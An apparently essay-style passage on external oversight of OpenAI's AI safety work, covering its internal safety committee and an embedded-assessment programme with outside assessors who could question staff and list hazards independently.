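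The remaining difficulty is who judges the case. OpenAI's reviewers are its own leaders, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the company's restructuring agreements allow this committee to require OpenAI to reduce particular risks. Outsiders have also begun to get more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes.

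Assessors who can talk to staff could learn things that aren't in any published rule. They could ask the night-shift engineer what she would do about a particular alert, whether she believes she is allowed to stop the run, and what her colleague told her at the shift handover. They could also list the hazards themselves before reading the company's safety case, then check which ones the company had left out.
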